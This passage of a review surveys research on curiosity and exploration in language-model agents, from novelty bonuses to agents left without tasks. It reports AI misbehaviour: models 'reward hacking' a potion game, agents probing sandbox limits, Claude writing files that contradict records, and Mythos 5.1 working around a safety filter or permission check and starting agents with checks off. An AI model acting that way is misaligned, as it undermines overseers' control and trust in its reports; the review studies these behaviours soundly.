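bonus = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token, given the problem and the earlier tokens)

A large bonus could tempt a model to write strange nonsense, so they cap it at a fraction of the original reward:

total reward = *r* + ω × min(|*r*|/κ, α × bonus)

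Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω usually shrinks during training so that exploration fades. With ω and α at 1, κ at 4, and *r* at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the totals come out as follows:

| | Predictable answer (bonus 0.1) | Unusual answer (bonus 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.75 |

The score is highest for an unusual right answer and lowest for a confident mistake. If a wrong answer gets 0 instead of −1, the cap is also 0, so unusual mistakes get no bonus.

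Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three percentage points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They also found that under ordinary training a model's confidence gradually stopped tracking whether it was right, and that the bonus reduced this problem.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, take a different approach with a method called i-MENTOR, which the February 2026 version of the paper calls IMAGINE. They use two tiny networks that each turn a problem and its answer into a number. One network has random weights that never change. The other learns to copy its output on the answers seen in training, so it copies well on familiar answers and badly on unfamiliar ones:

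novelty = (copy's output − fixed network's output)² / typical size of the variation in this error

Gao and colleagues give the novelty reward only to wrong answers. They add it after calculating the advantages, because otherwise a right answer could get a negative advantage merely for being less novel than the others.

They also score whole answers rather than every partial one. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial answers, most of them short. If the copying network were trained on all of them, long answers would score as novel simply because few were in its training data.

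With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 82.5% under the standard method. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, it rose from 67.1% to 71.3%. Gao and colleagues highlight an improvement of 22.23% on AIME 2024. Their other percentages are relative, and if this one is too, a model that had solved 10% of the problems would now solve about 12%.

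Other bonuses follow the same pattern. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical summaries of the answers, which takes no extra training. Dai and colleagues had less success when they sorted such summaries into cells and counted the answers in each, because most answers landed in the same few cells.

### Unusual text and new facts

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this curiosity, because bonuses like the one in CDE depend on a model's own output and not on how the world responds. The setting partly explains this dependence. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a model writing an answer moves from one state to the next by adding a token to its text. The result of each step is therefore certain. The model gets no response from the world to learn from until the checker marks its final answer, so developers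 who want a novelty reward can only attach it to the text.

In the example of the folder of forty files, an agent could write forty odd descriptions of what the folder might contain without opening anything. A bonus for improbable text would reward all forty descriptions, even though the information gain would be zero. The command that opens the informative settings file may be completely predictable, in which case it would earn no bonus.

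The objection applies less to another part of CDE. Dai and colleagues also train several networks to predict the reward an answer will earn, each on a different sample of past answers, and give a bonus where the predictions disagree. Disagreement is a sign of too little experience, so more experience should reduce it. The reward depends on a checker outside the model, so this bonus does concern something the system can learn about its surroundings, though only whether an answer will pass.

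None of this makes the methods less useful for mathematics, but a higher AIME score after "curiosity" training gives little reason to expect that a model will investigate an unfamiliar computer system more thoroughly. A bonus for improbable text could also make a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, and so harder to use for oversight.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

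*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and software explore Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters on a grid. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 each played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no score.

None of the software players in the study by Lidayan and colleagues was a language model. The researchers trained three types of reinforcement-learning agent from scratch, for a million steps each. The first type earned rewards for reaching varied states, the second for reaching unfamiliar ones, and the third, a control group, for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. A fourth type acted at random. The only language model in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified what people said while they played.

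The researchers calculated entropy, empowerment and information gain for every player. Entropy was highest for those who spread their time evenly over many situations. For information gain, they used a stand-in based on counting. If a player has tried an action in a given situation *N* times, the information gathered is:

information = log(1 + *N*)

The first try adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14. This measure is closer to a count bonus than to the information gain of the earlier sections, because a first try adds the same amount whether or not it reveals anything.

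Adults got further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure of progress, and had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment than all the trained agents. Children did about as well as the agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, but covered more of the map. The agents rewarded for variety had the lowest entropy of the three trained types. These agents worked from detailed descriptions of the screen, while the researchers measured variety in what a player was facing, carrying and gaining. The agents may therefore have sought differences that don't matter, such as the positions of trees, which would be a milder case of the noisy-TV problem.

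Adults who unlocked more achievements scored higher on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among children, only entropy and empowerment were higher in those who unlocked more. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try many actions that do nothing, which raises their information gain without helping them unlock achievements.

They also suggest that these quantities may help motivate people's exploration, but the correlations are weak evidence for that. A player who makes a pickaxe can reach new places and do new things there, so progress raises entropy and empowerment regardless of the player's motive. The empowerment score also sums over all the situations a player has experienced, so it tends to grow as the player sees more of the game.

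The children who more often stated goals to themselves, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80. The share of questions in the children's speech had no clear link to progress. The analysis included only ten children, and keen players may simply state more goals, but the finding is one more reason not to treat asking questions and exploring well as the same skill.

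The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who helped run the study, contrasts AI with people more broadly. Her *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) uses three stories about intelligence to explain what AI still can't do. HowTheLightGetsIn's *human minds are not machines*, a summary of one of her talks, describes large models as a "cultural technology" that summarises information from people, much as print did. It describes people, especially children, as explorers who learn by experimenting, playing and caring. Another study she worked on fits this view. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that children and adults pay attention to how much control they have when they intervene to learn about cause and effect.

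The results from Crafter support only part of her contrast. People explored effectively in 20 minutes without any reward, while the agents needed a million steps. But people brought a lifetime of experience to the game, and most of the children had played Minecraft. The children also didn't clearly beat the best curious agent. A language model would also bring prior knowledge, because it has read a lot about tools like those in the game, so its results could differ considerably from those of agents that started with nothing.

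### Exploring on instruction

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested language models in three unfamiliar worlds described in text: a household with objects to find and move, a set of simulated science experiments, and a crafting game with hidden recipes. They gave each model up to 100 steps and no task, but told it to explore freely and gather as much useful information as it could. The test therefore measures how well a model explores when asked, not whether it would choose to.

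For each world, the researchers listed checkpoints that a competent explorer should discover, such as rooms, important objects and things the agent can do with them. The score is a simple proportion:

coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

They then gave the knowledge from each exploration to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success on tasks changed:

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in task success (percentage points) |
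|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Persistence explains some of the gap between models. GPT-4.1 stopped after 25 to 51 steps on average, depending on the world, while Claude Opus 4.5 used 62 to 98. But Claude evidently also chose its steps far better than Llama did. Both used about 98 steps in the science world, where Llama found 34% of the checkpoints and Claude found 89%. Claude reached 97% coverage in the household world, so newer models will need a harder test.

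The second column matters more than the first for deciding whether exploration led to learning. Knowledge from the weaker explorers made Qwen3-4B slightly worse at its tasks, presumably because that knowledge was incomplete or misleading. Knowledge from Claude helped, but a strong model could also pass on things it knew before exploring. Asking Claude for advice without letting it explore would show how much of the gain came from exploration.

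Rewarding success at tasks made the two Qwen models explore less. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B gave up after about nine steps on average, compared with 50 before. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding success also makes an agent curious, at least for small models that practise in a few familiar worlds. Claude Opus 4.5 explored well, though it has presumably also had a great deal of task training, on a far wider range of problems.

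Ye and colleagues then mixed task training with training that rewarded coverage, using one exploration for every five attempts at a task. Qwen3-4B's success on tasks rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with the mixed training, and to 79.5% when it could also explore before starting. Training on coverage alone raised its success from 23.4% to 48.7%. In the runs that still failed, the mixed training reduced repeated actions from 63% to 25%, and agents recovered from 20% of their errors, up from zero.

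Coverage rewards an agent for finding out about the world, unlike a bonus for unusual text. It still doesn't require the agent to predict anything or to judge which discovery would be most informative. An agent that walked through every room in order could earn the full reward, and an unimportant checkpoint counts as much as an important one. The people who write the list of checkpoints also decide what is worth finding. If they treat every file in a folder as a checkpoint, the agent gets the same reward for opening the salary file as for any other, and training will encourage it to open them all.

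### First choices and ignored discoveries

A bandit task reduces exploration almost entirely to a choice between trying something new and repeating what has worked. The player must find the best of several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown odds by playing them. *TextBandit* (2025) presents the game to small language models in words. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, Qwen3-8B 37.5%, Llama 3.1 8B 31.6% and Phi-2 25.4%. The models often started with a random arm and kept returning to it even when another paid better.

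It is hard to rank the models from these results. The researchers removed the models' usual step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason instead of giving a short answer, which may explain why it did so much worse than a smaller model in the same family. A model that sticks with its first choice will also score well whenever that choice happens to be the best arm. The reported reward totals add no information, because each is almost exactly 12,500 times the best-arm rate. They appear to count correct choices rather than winnings, which would include occasional payouts from the other arms.

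An agent may also find something valuable and fail to use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, agents found documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%.

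Engländer concludes that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the result as evidence that agents don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. The result doesn't quite show this, because an agent could correctly predict what the command would do and still not run it. It might have a good reason not to, since using a ready-made solution looks like cheating, and developers try to train models not to cheat.

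Some of Engländer's other findings fit inattention better than restraint. How often agents used the solutions they found depended on their tools, computing budget and training data, and the settings that produced the most curiosity also gave the best results on the ordinary benchmarks. Even in those settings, agents ignored most of the solutions they found. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could plant useful information that nobody would mistake for cheating, such as a note that the server restarts at midnight, and see whether the agent changes its plans.

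## What models do when they choose the goal

Most of the tests so far gave the model a goal, even if it was only to explore. Other researchers have left more of the choice to the model by letting it pick from a short list of things to learn, giving it no task, or giving it access to a folder of office records and telling it to do what it wants. These experiments record the model's behaviour but not the computation behind it.

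### Six potions to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. The player picks one of six potions, then chooses two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills if the recipe is right and otherwise stays empty, and the recipes never change. Each potion has four possible ingredients, so a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24.

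The game begins with 12 practice attempts, two for each potion. For the next 144 attempts, the player decides which potion to make. The player then takes a surprise test, which requires making every potion four times without feedback, as well as two new ones whose recipes follow from the others. People earned nothing extra for learning a recipe. They had enough attempts to learn every recipe. In the version printed in the paper, four potions need two ingredients and two need four, so a player who never repeated a wrong recipe would find all six within 96 attempts.

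The five models played a text version that showed them all their earlier attempts and results. Each played 50 times. Four were general-purpose models from 2025, and the fifth, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments.

The main measure of choice is goal entropy, which uses the same formula as uncertainty but with natural logarithms instead of bits:

goal entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of a player's choices that went to each potion. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who picks all six equally often scores ln 6, or 1.79. Molinaro and colleagues also measured how often a player chose the same potion twice in a row. The surprise test shows how much the player learned. Success before the test doesn't show this, because a player can get a perfect record by repeating one known recipe 144 times.

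| | Correct when choosing freely | Correct in surprise test | Repeated the last potion | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

### Repeating a success, or a failure

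GPT-5 easily outperformed people before the test but did far worse than them on it. In at least half its runs, it made no mistakes in the 144 free attempts. In those runs, it must have found a recipe during practice and then made almost nothing else. Even a player who guesses at random, without repeating a guess, has about a 60% chance of finding at least one recipe in practice. GPT-5's median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one of the six recipes. Qwen3 behaved in much the same way.

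A player who wanted information would not keep making a potion it had already solved, because the feedback is never wrong and repeating a known recipe provides 0 bits. Starting with the easy potions is a sensible way to learn. The first attempt at an unsolved two-ingredient potion has an expected gain of about 0.41 bits, compared with 0.25 for a four-ingredient one, because a guess among 12 recipes is more likely to be right than a guess among 24.

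Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That may be too harsh. In the prompt, the researchers introduced a game about creating potions and asked which one the model would like to make. They didn't say that learning all the recipes mattered, so a model could reasonably have concluded that the aim was to fill the flask. However, most people given similar instructions set out to learn more than one recipe.

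In all 50 runs, the potion Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose most often was the first on the list. In at least half of those runs, it brewed nothing successfully in 144 free attempts. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so it must have tried the same wrong ones repeatedly. Molinaro and colleagues count Claude among the models that preferred easy potions, but on average it chose them 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. A habit of taking the first option explains its choices better than a preference for easy potions, because the first potion was easy in some versions of the game and hard in others.

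At the standard temperature of 1, Centaur's goal entropy was nearly as high as Gemini's. When Molinaro and colleagues set the temperature to 0, Centaur's entropy fell to 0.01, while Gemini's fell only to 1.30. Gemini still got 95% of the test right. The variety in Centaur's goals had come from random sampling, and Amayuelas and colleagues argue that this is true of current agents in general.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clear exception among the five. It moved between potions about as often as people did, learned nearly all the recipes, and sometimes cycled through all six in a fixed order, as people did when practising. But it spread its choices less evenly than people and rarely searched the way they most often did, by working through the ingredients in the order shown on the screen. Even so, its results show that a language model can choose goals in a way that leads to broad learning without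 being told to learn.

### Personas, reasoning and a second game

On the surprise test, scores varied much more between people than between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points for people and between 3 and 12 for the models. But success during the free attempts varied more between runs of Qwen3 than between people, presumably because it depended on whether a run happened to find a recipe that it could repeat. Molinaro and colleagues also compared each run with the person most similar to it across all the measures. For every model, the average gap was larger than the gap between a person and their closest match, so the models didn't behave like people, even unusual ones.

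A persona prompt did little to change this. Molinaro and colleagues described the original experiment's conditions to three of the models, including that the players were university students, and told them to act like those players. GPT-5's goal entropy went from 0.12 to 0.08, and Qwen3's stayed at 0.20. Gemini changed more, but in the wrong direction. It cycled through all six potions about ten times per run, compared with about twice for people.

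Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Qwen3 repeated its last potion 69% of the time instead of 94%, and its test score doubled to 38%. GPT-5 also learned a little more, but it varied its choice of potion even less, with goal entropy falling to 0.04, and its success rate at filling the flask in the free attempts rose to 99%. This makes it less likely that GPT-5's narrow choices in the main experiment were due to the minimal reasoning setting used there.

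Molinaro and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, a newer model, play the original game through a web browser, as people had. It chose the same potion twice in a row 84% of the time and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked. It may have done poorly partly because it had trouble using the website, which is a different skill from choosing a goal.

In another game, players chose a type of sea animal and tried to fill a net with it. They could switch to a different animal when a better offer came along, but they then lost whatever was in the net. People tend to stick with their choice for longer than they should. GPT-5 persisted more than people, and Centaur gave up too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30. Gemini behaved like people again, though it may have seen the public human data in training.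 For anyone supervising an agent, when it gives up a goal matters as much as which goal it picks, because it can waste a lot of time on a harmless goal that has stopped being worthwhile.

### Ten cycles without a task

The potion game has only six goals, but in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) let agents invent their own. He ran six models three times each in a program that starts the model again whenever it finishes, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model writes a private note to itself, which becomes the input for the next. The model also keeps its earlier messages and has a database where it can save, search and delete memories. It can write to a human operator, who answers but usually doesn't start a conversation. It has no other tools.

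Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In the first, which he calls systematic production, the agent gives itself a project and works through it. In the second, methodological self-inquiry, it runs experiments on its own thinking. In the third, recursive conceptualization, it develops a philosophy of its own nature.

| Number of runs | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy of its own nature |
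|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the o3 runs is a good example of self-directed inquiry. The agent decided to study how ants find food, and noticed that computer algorithms based on ant trails had no strong way to mark a bad route. It proposed a "negative pheromone" and wrote out the mathematics for a simple case, along with a Python program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code instead and listed four bugs.

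In one run, a Gemini agent investigated itself. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by writing to the operator about predictability, but it started by reading its own notes. It reported the failure as an exciting discovery and planned to predict only the general type of its next action. In one of the Claude Opus 4.1 runs, the agent began with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and moved on to theories of consciousness.

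Szeider says that some models adopted a single pattern "deterministically", but three runs per model are too few to support that. A model that chose projects only 70% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about a third of the time. The differences between models are probably real. If each run's pattern had been drawn at random in the overall proportions, three or more of the six models would have shown a single pattern in all three runs only about 3% of the time. The patterns also overlap. Grok's project, for example, was a simulation of emotions, which Szeider describes as having philosophical undertones.

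The word "spontaneous" in the paper's subtitle needs more caution. The system prompt tells the model that it can do what it wants, but it also describes an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would be disobeying. The prompt also says "You exist in cycles", which makes the model's own existence an obvious topic. In at least some runs, the operator gave further guidance. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator explained that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it.

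No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had only a database and a way to send messages, so they had few opportunities to do anything worse.

GPT-5's behaviour looks quite different in this experiment and in the potion game. In the potion game it made the same potion almost endlessly, but with no task it always started a project and developed it over several cycles. A tendency to finish things could explain both results, since a filled flask and a completed project are both successes. But someone who had seen only the potion game would not have expected GPT-5 to invent projects.

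### An office folder and an open instruction

Neither experiment gave the agents real work they could choose to do. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) put agents in folders of invented public-service records. One folder held proposals and budgets for a city where residents help decide how to spend public money. The others covered hospital ward staffing, a college's course catalogue, and river and lake monitoring. A specialist in each field checked that the records were plausible.

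Each folder contained problems that an attentive employee might notice, such as a review nobody had completed, a gap in the data, or an unfair allocation that was visible only by comparing two files. The records always contained the correct solution, and the team always had the authority to deal with the problem. Nothing in the folder changed during a run unless the agent changed it, so an agent that wrote a report at turn 30 couldn't have been reacting to a new email.

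Kozachek and Srivastava tested ten models as agents that could list, read and write files, create directories, run a restricted form of Python, and stop. They used three open prompts: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." They also used a fourth prompt that assigned a task, writing a short summary of the files. They ran each combination of model, folder and prompt 15 times, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

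Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. They included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest was probably Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

### Reading without acting

Fixed rules classified 84.1% of all turns as exploring, but this overstates the agent's curiosity because much of the exploring was repetition. In 27.3% of all turns, the agent reopened a file it had already read, which usually adds no information if the file is unchanged. It opened one of the working records for the first time in only 7.9% of turns.

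The contrast between the open prompts and the task was large:

| | Read the working records | Produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Summary task | 50.0% | 86.0% |

"Produced something" means the agent wrote a file or set itself a task in at least one turn. With an open prompt, agents nearly always read the records but seldom did anything with them. When given a task, most wrote the summary, but half didn't open the records they were supposed to summarise. Some of these agents may have taken "summarizing the files in the directory" to mean listing the folder's contents, which they could do from the file names and introductory notes.

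Kozachek and Srivastava also sorted the open-ended runs by the files left at the end. In 80.3% of runs, the agent had written nothing when it ran out of turns or time. In another 2.7%, it read at least five records and stopped. It wrote only filler, such as "hello world", in 6.3% of runs, and something specific and accurate in 9.3%. In the remaining 1.4%, at least one file contradicted the records, such as by giving the wrong budget figure.

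The models varied enormously around these averages. Apertus 8B, a small Swiss model, produced something in 90.0% of its open-ended runs and accounted for almost half of all productive runs with open prompts, but more than half of its open-ended runs produced only filler. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything. In one typical run, Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories, created four empty directories, and wrote the same sort of filler file three times.

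Claude Sonnet 4 produced more than its official production rate of 32.2% suggests. The rules give each turn one main label, so they miss files written in turns labeled as something else. Judging by the files left at the end, Claude wrote something specific in about half its open-ended runs. What it wrote was accurate in 37.2% of runs and contradicted the records in 13.3%. Sonnet 4 had spent all three of its runs in Szeider's experiment investigating itself, but when given a folder of records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped.

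### Waiting for instructions

An agent that does nothing may be waiting for someone to tell it what to do. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction or a clarification. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 62% of its runs. In an office, asking what to do might be the best response to "You have no assigned task." But the agents had no way to send a message, so the study counts a run as inactive even if the agent would have asked.

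That explanation accounts for only part of the inactivity. In 51.7% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote nothing and didn't mention needing an instruction or say it ought to leave the files alone. How often a model mentions needing an instruction also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In a smaller test in the college folder, Qwen2.5 7B did so in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with "Do whatever you would like to do" or a similar sentence, and 100% with another version that meant the same thing.

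Kozachek and Srivastava then tried a more natural request, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This made surprisingly little difference to nine of the models, which named one of the planted problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Like the agents in Engländer's study, they often found something relevant and then left it alone. Avoiding the appearance of cheating can't explain this result, because the request practically invited them to act.

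Unlike the other agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in this part of the study, usually acted on what it read. It worked on a planted problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% of runs it left a file that contradicted the records. So the finding that agents read but don't act may apply mainly to weaker models. A stronger agent can create a different problem for reviewers, who are more likely to miss a wrong number in a confident report than an empty folder.

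The still environment may also make agents look passive, because many real agents act when an email arrives or a colleague replies. *OpenLife* (2026) offers some evidence from six agents that ran for months and talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Their activity increased, but mostly because they were reacting to more messages. Activity they started themselves remained low. The project's developers blame software that didn't yet support long self-directed work well enough, and a world that gave the agents almost no way to earn money. The agents' unprompted writing did become more distinctive over time, but in conversation they all sounded much alike.

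### Why a full folder reduced boundary probing

Kozachek had previously run the same ten models with the same prompts and tools in a nearly empty folder. Agents produced something in 16.0% of those runs and 18.7% of the runs with records, a difference that could be due to chance. But boundary probing fell by about 60% with the records, from 0.87 turns per run to 0.34.

Most of this probing was mild. Agents typically reasoned about why Python wouldn't load a blocked library, and few tried to get out of the folder. Giving agents records reduced probing about as much as giving them an explicit task did. A likely reason is that an agent in an empty folder has little to examine except the folder's limits, while an agent with records can spend its turns on those. The other changes fit this explanation. Agents with records reread files 17.7 times per run instead of 13.9, and they were far more likely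 to say they needed an instruction, which agents in the empty folder did in only 1.2% of runs. A workplace setting may also lead a model to imitate a cautious employee, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The result held when Kozachek and Srivastava left out the two most unusual models, but it depends on the exact prompts. They reworded two of the open prompts without changing the meaning and retested two models. In the empty folder, one model's probing fell from about three turns per run to almost none, a bigger change than the records made. In the city budget folder, the new wording raised Llama's probing from 0.13 turns per run to between 0.6 and 1.0. A forecast based only on the empty folder would have overestimated probing in the full ones, and good behaviour in a full folder doesn't show what an agent will do when it runs out of things to read. The researchers intend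 the test for public bodies choosing a model, and their own university has already used it that way.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

Developers have tested some newer models without giving them a task, usually by letting two copies of a model talk to each other. In the Asterisk interview *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic says he set up open-ended conversations between copies of Claude and immediately noticed that they all seemed to follow a similar pattern. Copies of the early Claude 4 models tended to discuss consciousness and then drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, with long strings of celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters.

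In April 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that a developer publishes when it releases or announces the model.) Researchers ran 200 conversations for each of several models. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and began with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

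Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The real change is probably smaller, because the drop depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. Mythos Preview's most common topic, in half of its conversations, was uncertainty, particularly about its own experience. It often opened by saying that it was curious and asking the other copy what its experience was like, which is close to discussing consciousness.

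The endings changed too. Claude Opus 4.1 finished in the blissful state in 32% of its conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did so. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent for longer, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing why they couldn't stop talking. In one, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept replying to each other's farewells.

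The most useful finding about self-generated goals is the lack of directedness that Anthropic describes in all the models. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or a question to pursue, but dropped it within a few turns. These models were much stronger than most of those in the public-service study, but they didn't sustain a goal either. They had no files, tools or saved notes to help them, and their only new information came from a copy of the same model. An opening line about being curious is only a self-report. If curiosity had guided what came next, the question would presumably have lasted longer than a few turns.

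When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", the model seemed puzzled for about seven turns and then settled on a way to entertain itself. It usually wrote a long story with recurring characters and kept adding to it for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round-numbered turn. The model generated this goal itself and pursued it for far longer than any pair pursued a shared question, but the storytelling involved no search for information.

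The conversation partner also influences the direction. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or a different model. When talking to itself, each model settled into its own habits, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models' partners began to adopt their habits. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, and they began to comment on the conversation as it did, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. These debates had set topics, so having nothing to do can't be the only cause of the habits.

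Three later Anthropic system cards don't list a test of this kind in their contents: the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the July card for Claude Opus 5, and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They report which tasks the models prefer. Mythos 5 favoured creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Choosing between tasks that somebody else has written is less open-ended than inventing a project.

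The September card also describes Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic checked, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic says these actions served the user's task, not an independent goal. That fits the weak self-direction in the other tests, but people had nearly always given the model a task, so the monitoring provides little evidence of how it would behave if someone left it running with the same access and no task.

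## How easily curious behaviour is prompted, trained or imitated

Most of the agents that worked without a task still had a prompt written by a person, and Szeider's prompt came close to ordering them to explore. Prompting is the easiest way to make a model look curious. Developers can also train a model to sound curious, and on a public network people can write an agent's posts for it. In each case, an observer may credit the agent with curiosity that came from a person.

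### A curious student and a human with no emotions

Wang and colleagues gave their curiosity questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, under different persona prompts, including "a curious student" and a human with no emotions. Its ratings differed substantially between personas on all six subscales.

Some of that difference is unsurprising, because several subscales concern feelings, such as frustration at an unsolved problem, and a model playing a human without emotions should rate those items low. The score therefore describes the character the model is playing. Wang and colleagues report only questionnaire scores for these personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's choices would change too.

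Wang and colleagues also tracked the curiosity score across the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer revises a set of internal numbers called activations, and normally only the last layer's activations are converted into next-token probabilities. To score earlier layers, they used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to an earlier layer as if the network ended there. The score stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last four. They conclude that "curiosity" takes shape late and does not drive the computation throughout.

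The analysis shows when a rating becomes readable and that the persona changes the layer at which high scores appear, but it can't support the larger conclusion. A score near zero presumably means that the lens gave hardly any probability to any rating. It can't mean low curiosity, because the lowest rating on the questionnaire is 1. Earlier layers may also hold the relevant information in a form that the final conversion can't read. An unrelated question, such as one about cheese, might produce the same late rise, and without that comparison the pattern may have nothing to do with curiosity. Finding a computation that steers the model towards information would require an intervention like the one that Amayuelas and colleagues propose, which disables the signal behind the model's choices.

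### One instruction to explore

A prompt can also change what an agent does. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent from Qwen3-4B that could list, read and write files, and that set its own task when a user gave it none. In the system prompt, they encouraged it to be curious by exploring its surroundings, reading and summarising the files, and keeping notes. They call this "programmed curiosity". The agent did not choose to look through the files without this encouragement, and with it the agent often got stuck rereading the same ones.

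The agent chose conventional tasks for itself. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all common exercises in training data. Sometimes it did not record that it had finished a task, and set itself the same one in the next run. Its tasks became more varied when Nachkov and colleagues encouraged it to record each task, its actions and the outcome, so poor record-keeping explains some of what looked like a lack of curiosity. These observations are of one very small model and are reported without counts.

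*TerraLingua* (2026) measures the effect of prompting in a grid world where food is scarce. The experiment starts with 20 agents, all running a mid-sized DeepSeek model from 2025. Agents live for at most 100 steps, can produce offspring, and can leave written notes that other agents read and edit. The researchers tried three prompts, with five runs each. One contained only the rules of the world. The "minimal" prompt added that the agent had no set goal and could choose its own, and that the world's deeper rules "await your discovery". The "creative" prompt described an agent driven to create and innovate, and encouraged it to experiment and take risks.

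| Prompt | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Minimal | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Creative | 108 | 9.6 |

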